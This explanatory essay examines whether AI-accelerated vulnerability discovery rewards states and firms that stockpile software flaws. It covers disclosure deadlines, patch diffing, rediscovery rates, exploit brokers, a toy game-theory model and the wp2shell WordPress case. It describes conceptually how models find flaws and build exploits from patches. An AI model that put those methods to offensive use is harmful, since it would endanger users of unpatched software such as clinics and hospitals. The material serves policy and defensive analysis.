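# AI vulnerability discovery and the race between states: does speed favour the least scrupulous?

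## Software flaws: how they are found, reported, kept and fixed

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is the working code or procedure that uses the flaw. Software companies look for flaws to repair them, while intelligence services and criminals look for them to break in. The search used to take weeks or months of skilled human work, but since early 2026 AI models have been able to do much of it in hours. As a result, competing governments and AI firms have far more flaws in hand, and must decide whether to report each one and get it fixed or keep it and use it. Much of the disagreement among people who worry about AI and hacking is about whether competition rewards reporting flaws or keeping them.

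### How a flaw gets into a program

Suppose a small company sells a program that runs office printers over a network. One of its programmers sets aside room in memory for a job name of 64 characters and forgets to check that the name fits. Anyone who sends a longer name overwrites adjacent memory that the program needs for something else. Usually the program crashes, but a skilled attacker can choose the extra characters so that it runs the attacker's own instructions.

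This is a memory-safety flaw, common in languages such as C, which leave the programmer to manage memory. Such mistakes survive partly because of haste. The abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, reprinted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), blames an industry that for decades put rapid release ahead of secure design. But some flaws start out as harmless slips. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every large video service relies on. A programmer made the slip in 2003, a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, and every human reviewer and automated test missed it for the next 16 years.

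### Who looks for flaws, and what they gain

If the printer company finds the flaw, it can protect its customers and avoid an embarrassing breach, and only it can repair the program for everyone. An outside researcher who finds the flaw can earn public credit and often money, since many companies run a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for each valid report. A state can use the flaw to get into the computers of people it wants to spy on or disrupt, and a criminal can use it to steal or to hold a business to ransom.

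Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, collected about 177,000 software flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. Individual researchers had found about 53% of them, other organisations and projects 16.5%, and the software makers' own teams 4%. No source named a finder for the other 27%. The makers' share is probably too low, since Mosk counted an internal find only where a source said so. A bigger limitation is that the data cover only disclosed flaws. A flaw that a spy agency or a gang has found and kept secret is missing until somebody else finds it or catches it in use, so nobody can estimate from these data how many flaws are being kept secret.

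States find some software flaws themselves and buy others. *The Offensive Cyber Industry and U.S.-China Relations with Winnona Bernsen* (Bernsen, Sherman and Patja, 2025) describes a trade in which defence contractors, spyware firms, brokers and lone hackers supply governments. A hacker who does not know a government buyer goes through a broker, who may sell to another broker, and the hacker may never learn who ends up using the flaw. These buyers most want zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no fix available because the software's maker does not know of them or has not yet repaired them. Many break-ins do not require a zero-day, because people fall for fake emails and forget to update their software. But a zero-day also opens machines whose owners have done everything right, and these tend to be the machines a great power cares about.

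### How a language model searches

Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, and their method with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, was surprisingly plain. They put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. The model then worked in a loop:

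1. It read the code and formed a guess about where something might go wrong.
2. It ran the program to test the guess, adding diagnostic code where that helped.
3. It dropped or revised the guess if nothing happened, and tried again.
4. It wrote a report with steps to reproduce the flaw, or reported that it had found none.

In the printer program, the model would identify the 64-character space, search for a length check, find none, and send a very long job name, which would crash the program.

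To cover a large project, the researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that handles raw data from the internet gets a 5. They then ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file, and had a final copy read every report and discard the trivial ones. With this method, the model examines files that a human expert would skip, assuming someone had already checked them.

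Language models make confident mistakes, and a pile of plausible but wrong reports would waste the time of the people who have to read them. For memory-safety flaws, automatic checkers crash a program the moment it touches memory it should not touch, so a wrong guess takes almost no effort to discard. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws of this sort, found with an earlier model, and all 112 turned out to be real. Memory-safety flaws make up about 17% of the published flaws that Mosk used to measure exposure to AI search, but 36% of those in products from a group of 13 large US organisations that includes Apple, Google and Microsoft. So the flaws that AI finds most easily are concentrated in the operating systems and browsers that everyone else depends on.

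Logic flaws are harder to find. Imagine that the printer program also has an administrator's page that lets in anyone who leaves the password blank. The program runs without crashing and does exactly what its code tells it to do, so only someone who understands what a login page is for can see the problem. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could often distinguish what code does from what it is meant to do, and that it found several ways to bypass logins entirely. They also concede that their near-perfect check on whether a finding is real doesn't work for logic flaws, which means more work for human reviewers.

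An attacker who finds a flaw may still be unable to use it. Modern systems have layers of defence, and getting through them often requires chaining several flaws together. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, including some that an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not turned any of the remote flaws into a working attack. It did much better when it started from an ordinary user's account on the machine, where it combined two, three or four flaws to take full control. These results date from the spring of 2026, so they are better treated as a minimum for what AI can do.

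### Reporting a flaw or keeping it

A researcher who wants the printer flaw fixed will normally follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and publishing after an agreed period, often 90 days. The deadline exists because makers are slow without one. Google Project Zero (2019), the policy page of a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that its researchers had let makers choose the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, makers had met the team's deadlines for 95.5% of the flaws it reported.

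The alternative is to stockpile the flaw, which means keeping it secret to use later. Anyone who does this is betting that nobody else will find it. US officials have long called this belief NOBUS, for "nobody but us". The bet fails if a second party finds the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. Google Project Zero considered rediscovery common enough to justify disclosure deadlines even before AI models were good at finding flaws.

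It now seems to be getting more common, as one would expect when many people point similar models at the same code. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a rising rate, without giving a figure, and cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives the same reason for cutting Project Zero's deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

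Google is moving to a 30-day deadline gradually in response to reasonable objections from makers. They told Google that an immediate change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while makers were still speeding up their repairs. They also worried that engineers would fix flaws with deadlines before more dangerous flaws without them, and that some companies would decide the deadline was impossible to meet and stop trying. Flaws that attackers are already using get much less time, seven days under both companies' rules.

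### What a fix gives away

Say the printer company gets a report, adds the missing length check and releases a new version. Around the same time, the flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a catalog with one record for each publicly disclosed flaw. An authorised issuer, which may be the maker, reserves a number and later publishes the record with a description and at least one public reference. If the report is invalid or a duplicate, the issuer can reject the record.

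The printer flaw has now gone from a zero-day to an n-day, a vulnerability that is public and has a fix but is still open wherever nobody has installed the fix. An attacker can compare the old version of the program with the new one, a technique called patch diffing, and see that the only change is a check on the length of job names. This reveals where the mistake was and roughly how to trigger it. Withholding the technical details does not help much, because anyone can compare the two versions.

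Patch diffing used to take scarce experts a long time, and that delay protected people who updated late. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant found that 16 of the 25 n-days it studied had taken attackers a month or more to exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much of that delay remains. They gave Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and the model built working exploits for 8 of them, the first in just under an hour. They also gave it 21 fixes to the core of Microsoft Windows, whose source code is not public. It crashed the unpatched system with 18 of those flaws, all within six hours, and produced 8 complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control.

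The Firefox test used only the browser's code engine, and the Windows exploits only help an attacker who already has an account on the machine. A real campaign also has to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, Xiao and colleagues compare these hours with Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, which is relatively fast but typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11. Even though Firefox updates itself, the fixes in the test sat in its public source code for a median of 19 days before a release delivered them to users.

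Silvanovich concludes that defenders should plan as if the time from patch to exploit were zero, and Google's Project Zero no longer allows an extra 30 days for a patch to spread. Anthropic still waits after a patch before it shares full technical details, but it has shortened the wait from 45 days to 30. Google's position looks more consistent with Anthropic's own experiments.

### Why some machines stay open

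The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on the machines that need it. Some offices will update the printer program the same evening, while others will still be running the old version next year. The delay isn't always due to negligence; Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that technical staff often have to test a patch to make sure it doesn't crash their systems, and that many patches require downtime. It adds that most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched. Supply chains make the gap longer. When a chip company repairs its code, the phone maker still has to build the repair into its own update, and Willis (2025), also writing for Project Zero, points out that the flaw isn't fixed for the phone's owner until that update is installed. The problem is worse for hospital devices and factory controls,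 many of which can only be updated in fixed maintenance windows.

No organisation can patch everything at once, so defenders need to know which flaws attackers are using. In Mosk's data, only about 1% of published flaws show evidence of use within two or three months. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known list of exploited flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of use in real attacks and a clear remedy before it goes on the list. A failed attack counts as use, but scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing demonstration code does not. The list therefore lags behind actual attacks, and a zero-day that a state uses carefully can stay off it for years.

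Even flaws on the list stay open for a long time. A report by the telecoms company Verizon, cited by CISA officials in CyberScoop, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to put the riskiest flaws first, judging them by whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attack can be automated and how much control it gives the attacker. Agencies must fix the worst within three days, but at one large agency only 1% of flaws were in this group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

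### What "least scrupulous" means

The least scrupulous actor in a race over flaws keeps them instead of reporting them, uses them before a fix exists, and gives little weight to harm to third parties. This describes conduct, and an actor can do some of these things without the others. An intelligence service might hold the printer flaw for two years and use it once, against a single foreign ministry. That would do little direct damage, but it would leave every office with that program exposed to anyone who rediscovered the flaw. A ransomware gang might keep no flaws secret but wait for the patch, compare the old and new versions, and attack every clinic that is late to update, leaving its victims much worse off.

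Slow reporting can look like stockpiling to outsiders. By April 2026 Anthropic had found thousands of flaws that it believed to be serious, but software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of its potential findings, partly because Anthropic had people check reports before sending them. Users are equally exposed whether the finder is still reviewing a flaw or keeping it for an attack. The difference is whether the finder intends to use the flaw, and outsiders can judge that only indirectly, by whether and how quickly the finder reports it.

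The label "least scrupulous" has to follow from what an actor did with a particular flaw, not from its country. A government can report one flaw and keep the next secret, and a US agency, a Chinese contractor, an exploit broker or an AI firm can each behave well with one flaw and badly with another. Bernsen and colleagues describe hackers in China and the West as far more alike than different, drawn to the work by money, loyalty to their country or love of the craft.

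## Why a race might reward the least scrupulous, and why it might not

People who expect AI to reward this sort of conduct usually have an argument with four steps in mind, though few of them spell it out:

1. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to fix them all.
2. Keeping a flaw pays the person who found it, while reporting it helps everyone who runs the software, rivals included.
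3. States and companies that fear falling behind drop restraints they would otherwise accept.
4. Faster discovery therefore multiplies the advantage of those who keep flaws and use them.

The first three steps have decent support. The fourth is weaker, because AI also speeds up the people who look for flaws in order to fix them. Most of the disagreement is about what happens when everyone gets faster at once.

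### One flaw against a thousand

Suppose a large program has 1,000 flaws, all equally hard to find. In a year the maker's security team finds and fixes 100 of them, and an attacker finds one. The chance that the team has fixed the attacker's flaw is only 10%, so the attacker still gets in nine times out of ten. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an early attempt to answer that question with data, restates the older argument behind this example, that a defender has to work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent even one break-in.

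That sum overstates the attacker's advantage, though, because finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that it makes little sense to ask whether computer networks in general favour attackers, because the answer depends on which two organisations are fighting, what each wants, and how well each manages complicated technology. Her main case is Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. She concludes that it very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost the Iranians. Attackers do better when they want something simpler, such as copying files, and when the defender is badly run.

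Slayton attributes much of the attacker's cost to skilled people, and AI is now replacing some of them. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite a test by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which a full attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about £65 in March 2026. They expect the cost of a sophisticated attempt to keep falling fast. So Slayton's objection to the first step is weaker than it was in 2017, at least on the attacker's side.

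### Why restraint looks expensive

A software flaw is a piece of information, so two parties can know about it at once without either realising that the other does. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) compare it to the location of buried treasure. The finder has to choose whom to tell, and malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the software's maker, sometimes far more.

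Governments face a similar choice even when no money is involved. Suppose a spy agency finds a flaw in Windows and reports it to Microsoft. The fix protects the country's own hospitals, but it also protects the foreign ministry whose files the agency wanted to read. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash exploit and burn*, treats zero-days as a strategic resource that one country can deny to another. Since 2016, she writes, China has funnelled zero-days from the East Asian market to its military and intelligence services, partly to keep the United States from getting the same capabilities there. On this view, reporting a flaw to the software's maker means giving away a strategic resource.

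The third step follows fairly directly. DeSombre Bernsen calls the American way of buying exploits fragmented and risk-averse, and argues that the United States must compete with China for supply if it wants to compete in cyberspace at all. A similar worry came up in September 2026, when leading figures in the AI industry discussed slowing the technology down. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) reports that opponents of a voluntary slowdown feared what it would do to competition with China. In both cases, a rival's behaviour has become a reason to be less cautious, though neither case proves that fear made anyone drop a restraint they would otherwise have kept.

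*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this logic in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Several teams of differing ability each decide how many safety precautions to take, and precautions slow a team down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. A team that would hate to see a rival win therefore cuts its precautions to improve its odds, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs too. Hostility between teams can make disaster more likely, and so can adding more teams, especially if taking risks improves a team's chances more than skill does. Surprisingly, the danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities.

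Reporting a flaw is a bit like taking a safety precaution in that model, because the finder gives up an advantage for general safety. But unlike the AI race, a contest over flaws has no finishing line, so a state that reports one flaw can look for another. The harm is also much less evenly spread. A disaster in the AI race ruins every team, whereas a country with few networked computers might barely notice a flaw that shuts down its rival's hospitals.

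### When both sides speed up

Even if the first three steps are right, it doesn't follow that speed favours attackers. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their effort. According to the summary in Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), extra effort on both sides helps attackers while the total is low and defenders once it is high, because a fixed piece of software has a finite number of flaws. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, and the attacker can use whatever the defender missed. This advantage shrinks once both search very thoroughly, because the defender has then found nearly every flaw.

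In an invented example, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender have the same chance of finding each one. If that chance is 10%, the attacker finds about 10 flaws, but the defender has already fixed one of them, leaving 9 to use. The attacker has about 25 usable flaws if the chance is 50%, 9 if it is 90%, and 1 if it is 99%. Equal progress therefore helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

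Optimists about AI and security are in effect betting that important software will soon be near the 99% end. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, points to 271 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, found with Mythos Preview and fixed, so attackers can no longer use them. He expects automatic finding and fixing of flaws to become a normal part of writing software and to make programs much more secure.

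The main difficulty is that the number of flaws doesn't stay at 100. Murphy and Stone note that updates, new features and new employees all create openings, and that even a repair can introduce a new flaw. They also cite Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones. A browser that is heavily searched for flaws could still reach the safe end of the curve while the software in a hospital scanner stays near the beginning. For the next few years, it seems more useful to ask which programs have passed the halfway point than whether cyberspace as a whole has.

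### "The death of NOBUS"

In the autumn of 2026, Chang Che, who writes for The New Yorker, replied more directly to the four-step argument in an essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the essay, summarises it. A state could once keep a flaw secret for years because nobody else was likely to find it. Now far more people can search, and any of them might find the same flaw next week, so a secret that once stayed useful for a decade may be worthless by the time anyone wants to use it.

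Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times reporter who investigated the trade in cyberweapons, told Che that this was "the death of NOBUS". She thinks people now have to fix every flaw as fast as they can, because somebody else's model can find it too. She also expects exploit brokers to disappear gradually, and asked why a government would pay millions of dollars for something it could find with a $450 model.

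Perlroth doesn't deny that states used to benefit from keeping flaws secret. She thinks Chinese hackers' use of zero-days rose sharply after a 2021 law gave Beijing more control over them, and she called this an incredible step forward for China. So she could accept the four-step argument for the years before AI and reject it for the years after.

The reply holds only if other people's models are good enough to find the same flaws. There is some evidence that they are: Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a flaw is easier to recognise when you already know one is there. Still, Mythos Preview seems to be only months ahead, and a stockpile of flaws has to last for years.

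Perlroth's question about the $450 model can also be used against her conclusion. If a flaw costs so little to find, a spy agency that loses one to a patch can cheaply find another. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), a game-theory paper on why firms hide flaws, mentions a similar pair of opposing effects. AI could make a flaw more valuable to an attacker by making it cheaper to turn into a working attack, while a larger supply of flaws pushes the price down. The paper leaves the question of which effect is larger to future work.

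Che also argues that the United States should adapt better than China. According to InternetUA, he cites the fact that nine of the ten largest American technology companies run bug bounties, against six of ten in China, and that Apple and Google will pay millions of dollars for a critical zero-day, while Tencent's programme, a leading one in China, pays at most $15,000. American companies that fail to protect their users also risk class-action lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Che adds that the United States was much quicker than China to patch a serious flaw in the web language PHP made public that autumn.

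This argument is persuasive for companies like Apple but less so for the rest of the economy because, as Murphy and Stone point out, a company that suffers a breach rarely has to pay for the harm to its customers or to society.

### How often two people found the same flaw before AI

The arguments on both sides depend on the rate of rediscovery. Two research teams measured it in 2017, when human experts still did most of the searching. Their figures are now out of date, but they give some idea of what AI has been changing.

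The first team, Ablon and Bogart (2017) at RAND, an American research organisation, had unusual access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. More than half of the underlying flaws were still publicly unknown. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* found that a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, though about a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that indicated whether a flaw would be short-lived or long-lived. For a given stockpile, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of its flaws after a year.

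Ablon and Bogart explain that a government's case for keeping flaws secret depends on how many of them its rivals also hold. If two rival states hold the same flaws, neither gains much from secrecy, since each could protect itself by getting them fixed. If their stockpiles barely overlap, a state that reports a flaw loses a means of attack without taking one from its rival. The 5.7% figure suggested a small overlap, which gave some support to keeping flaws secret.

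There are good reasons to be cautious about the figure. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the collection was small and perhaps untypical, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, which is not quite what worries critics of stockpiling. The data would not show whether a rival had found one of these flaws and secretly used it. Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days, told Motherboard that in his experience they last about one year on average and three at most.

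Herr, Schneier and Morris collected more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often two separate parties had disclosed the same one. Their first version, in July 2017, put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%, according to The Hill. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was that high, governments should keep fewer flaws secret or examine each decision more closely. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted two mistakes. One was that some of the Chrome "duplicates" were automatic entries from Google's own testing software or repeat reports from a single person. The corrected version, in October, put the rate at 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

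The remaining gap between 5.7% and 12.7% probably reflects, at least in part, the different flaws each study examined. RAND studied flaws that professionals had chosen to exploit and keep secret, while Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported in some of the most heavily searched software in the world, where one would expect more people to find the same flaw. Herr and colleagues also found that, for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. Similarly, Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for a little over two years before researchers at Google and at a Finnish company found it independently within days of each other.

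These rates also roughly indicate where software stood on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve before AI. In the example with 100 flaws, who benefits from more searching depends on the chance that a second party has found a given flaw. A rate of 6% to 13% a year is well below half, and even over the RAND collection's full 14 years, only 40% of the flaws became public. If that is even roughly right, AI arrived when more searching by everyone would help attackers first, and defenders only after a good deal more. This inference is crude because real flaws differ enormously in how hard they are to find, but it is a reason to take the fourth step of the argument seriously in the short run.

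### A small model of the choice

It helps to put the two arguments into a single model. The one below comes from no published source and uses invented numbers. It has four quantities:

- *b* is what the keeper gains each year from a secret flaw.
- *d* is the rate at which defenders find the flaw, after which it is useless to everyone. A rate of 0.05 a year means the flaw lasts 20 years on average, and a rate of 2 means it lasts six months.
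- *r* is the rate at which a rival finds the flaw independently.
- *L* is the loss that the keeper counts for each year in which the rival has the flaw too.

*L* depends on how many of the keeper's own machines are exposed and how much the keeper cares about other people's. It can be low because the keeper has few exposed machines or because it does not care about harm to others.

The gain is simple. The flaw lasts 1/*d* years on average, so the keeper expects to gain *b*/*d*. For the loss, think of the rival and the defenders as racing to find the flaw. The rival gets there first with probability *r*/(*d* + *r*), which is its share of the combined rate. When that happens, defenders still need another 1/*d* years on average, because at a constant rate of discovery the time they have already spent brings them no closer. The expected loss is therefore *L* times *r*/(*d* + *r*) times 1/*d*.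 Subtracting it from the gain gives the value of keeping the flaw:

(1/*d*) × (*b* − *L* × *r*/(*d* + *r*))

If reporting the flaw is worth zero, keeping it is worth more whenever *b*/*L* is greater than *r*/(*d* + *r*). The table shows the value of keeping it for three actors who each gain *b* = 1 a year but count different losses.

| Speed of discovery | *L* = 3 | *L* = 1.25 | *L* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
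| Both slow (*d* = 0.05, *r* = 0.05) | −10 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Both ten times faster (*d* = 0.5, *r* = 0.5) | −1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Rival faster (*d* = 0.5, *r* = 2) | −2.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Defenders faster (*d* = 2, *r* = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

The slow rates are close to the RAND figure, though perhaps a little low. RAND's average life of 6.9 years would mean a *d* of about 0.14, and Brown's estimate of one year would mean a *d* of 1.

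When both sides get ten times faster, every number shrinks to a tenth and none changes sign. Perlroth is right that the stockpile loses most of its value, but the actors who kept flaws before still have a reason to keep them. They would stop only if reporting a flaw brought some reward. Suppose that reward is fixed at 2, in money or goodwill. At the slow rates, the second and third actors ignore it, since keeping is worth 7.5 and 15. At the faster rates, keeping is worth only 0.75 and 1.5, so both would do better to report. A lone researcher can collect a reward like that from a bug bounty, but a spy agency mostly can't.

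The number of flaws matters too. If AI also lets an agency that keeps flaws secret find ten times as many a year, each worth a tenth as much, their total yearly value stays the same. The agency just has to use them soon after finding them, because it can no longer save them for a crisis.

A faster rival changes who keeps flaws. The most exposed actor would not have kept them anyway, the middle one becomes indifferent, and only the actor with the lowest *L* still clearly gains. Adding more rivals has much the same effect. If five rivals each search at the slow rate of 0.05, and the loss is the same however many of them have the flaw, the middle actor's value falls from 7.5 to slightly below zero. This version of the race best fits the original worry, because the actors who still keep flaws are those with the least to lose or the least concern for anyone else.

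When defenders are faster, every actor, even the most exposed, gains a little by keeping flaws secret, because a rival will seldom find one before it is fixed. The gain is so small that a reward of 0.5 for reporting would persuade all three actors to report.

The fraction *r*/(*d* + *r*) is below 1 at any speed of discovery, so an actor that gains at least as much from having a flaw as it loses when a rival has it will prefer keeping the flaw to reporting it for nothing. Faster discovery can make that actor's flaws less valuable, but cannot by itself make the actor report them. Perlroth's argument is therefore strongest for actors that already have a lot to lose.

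In the model, *L* contains only the losses that the keeper counts, so a positive number in the table doesn't mean that keeping the flaw is good for the world. The model also doesn't reflect that discoveries tend to cluster, as the 2017 data suggest, or that two people using the same AI model on the same code are hardly searching independently.

Using a flaw can also reveal it. A Lawfare analysis of a Chinese espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude argued that AI's speed and scale mainly help hackers who care more about breaking into many systems than about staying hidden, and that Western governments would probably stick to their slower methods. In the model's terms, a noisy attacker raises *d*, which shortens the life of the flaw for everyone who holds it, including a spy who had hoped to use it quietly for years.

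### Organisations that patch slowly

The model's most serious omission is the patch gap, which begins when defenders find a flaw. While it lasts, any attacker can work out the flaw from the fix, including those who never found one of their own. In the model, a flaw is useless as soon as defenders find it.

The gap between a fix's release and its installation has little effect on the choice between keeping a flaw secret and reporting it, because the gap follows the fix in either case. It does affect who benefits from faster discovery. Suppose the gap lasts three months and everyone can use the flaw throughout. An actor who gains 1 a year and counts losses of 0.5 a year has a net gain of 0.125, while one who counts losses of 3 a year has a net loss of 0.5. Slow patching therefore benefits the actors with the least to lose, even if they keep no flaws secret.

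AI has sped up the search for flaws more than it has shortened this gap. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* concludes that Mythos and similar models have made discovery faster without a matching gain in repairs. Six weeks after Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos, Risky Business reported an early count of more than 1,500 confirmed serious flaws and almost 100 patches.

Murphy and Stone argue that the heaviest losses will fall on what they call trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. Such organisations are fairly common. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

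They argue that neglecting security was often a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce, many could earn a good living in legal software jobs, and the police caught some of the rest. There were far more vulnerable companies than people available to attack them. Suppose a gang could expect to get £1,000 out of a small clinic. The clinic was fairly safe when an attack took an expert two weeks, but it is no longer safe if an attempt costs £65. In 2025, Murphy and Stone forecast that many such organisations would spend more on security only after an attack had hurt them. The forecast fits Woodward and Rogoyski's finding a year later that the AI-assisted campaigns observed so far got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet.

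This is also a problem for the optimistic reading of Garfinkel and Dafoe. Their curve favours the defender only if the defender keeps up with the attacker, and finding a flaw doesn't protect an organisation that doesn't install the fix. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, if attackers learn to find 90% of them while a clinic still closes only 10%, the attackers have 81 flaws to choose from, compared with 9 when both sides were slow.

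## What finding a flaw costs: the WordPress case and the exploit market

In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at a British security firm, found a way to take over a standard WordPress website without an account or password. WordPress is free software that runs hundreds of millions of websites, and nobody had reported a flaw this serious in its core code for almost a decade. Kues found it with an AI model and estimated that the computing cost about $25. He believed an exploit broker would have paid $500,000 for the flaw, but he reported it to WordPress.

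The flaw became known as wp2shell. Those two prices are good evidence that searching for a flaw has become cheap, but people often cite them as proof that AI has made hacking cheap. An attacker has other costs, and it is less clear how far those have fallen.

### Ten hours of searching

Kues describes the search in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). RCE, or remote code execution, means running your own instructions on somebody else's machine. OpenAI had published the prompt that its model GPT-5.6 Sol used to solve a well-known mathematical problem, and Kues adapted it to look for flaws. He gave the Ultra version of the model a clean copy of the WordPress code, let it run four agents at once, and told it to work for at least six hours before giving up. He also removed the project's change history so the model had to work from the code itself. Because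 models sometimes assume an unlikely setup to make an attack work, he required one that would work against a typical site.

When Kues came back, the model had found a flaw that let anyone read a site's database. He didn't quite believe it, so he set up a fresh WordPress site on another server and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address, which it did within a couple of minutes. Reading the database doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the site, because WordPress stores passwords in a scrambled form. Kues asked whether the model could go further, and about four hours later it had found a way to take full control. CyberInsider puts the total running time at a little over ten hours.

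The $25 is a rough figure based on a retail price. Kues used half of his weekly allowance on a $200 subscription, and OpenAI may have spent more or less than $25 on the computing. The figure also leaves out every similar search that found nothing, and Kues's own time, including the day he spent afterwards working out what the model had done and writing a report. But even if only one search in 1,000 succeeded, the computing would cost $25,000 per success, still a twentieth of the broker's price.

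The mistake that made a full takeover possible was also fairly recent. According to Cyber Security News' *Critical wp2shell RCE Vulnerability*, it arrived with WordPress 6.9, and older versions had at most the database flaw. A routine update had added a new mistake to some of the most widely used software in the world, so AI was not clearing out a fixed stock of old ones here.

### What the attackers paid

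WordPress released a fix on 17 July and, unusually, forced automatic updates on supported sites. Kues's firm held back the details to give people the weekend to update, but this gave them very little extra time. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records suspicious probing at 23:29 UTC that same day and the first clear attempt to use the database flaw 13 minutes later. Working exploit code was public within about a day. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) dates the first reports of mass attacks to 19 July. By the time Kues published his full account on 20 July, two other security teams had independently rebuilt the whole attack.

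These attackers did not need to spend $25 on a search, let alone $500,000, because the fix showed them where to look. AI also sped up the next stage, which is moving from control of a website to the more useful control of the server it runs on. Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre* estimates that this would usually take a skilled operator a few weeks. One of the two teams did it in less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

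Kues's firm behaved well by most of the standards in this debate, since it reported the flaw and waited for a fix. However, two days before the fix came out, it warned its paying customers and told them how to protect themselves. This helped the customers, but each extra person who knows about an unfixed flaw makes a leak slightly more likely, and a leak would have harmed the sites that hadn't been warned.

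### What a broker's customer is buying

A price of $500,000 is less surprising next to $25 given the work it pays for. The people DeSombre Bernsen interviewed said that before AI models could do this work, an exploit for a widely used product took six to eighteen months of full-time research and engineering. They guessed that thousands of people in the world could do it, but only a few hundred at most could do it well. Once the flaw was found, the seller still had to check that the exploit worked every time, worked on more than one version of the product, and would not alert the target. A firm missing one exploit in a chain may buy it from a broker.

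Much of the final price never reaches the person who did this work. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that the government that eventually buys it might pay $750,000 to $1 million. On those figures, the middlemen keep roughly nine-tenths of the money, mainly for making an introduction. In her interview with Lawfare, DeSombre Bernsen and colleagues also discuss how some agencies won't tell sellers what they want. A firm can spend a year on an exploit that no agency needs. Since nobody tells the firm that either, it may keep the flaw to itself, which leaves the software's users exposed even though no one benefits.

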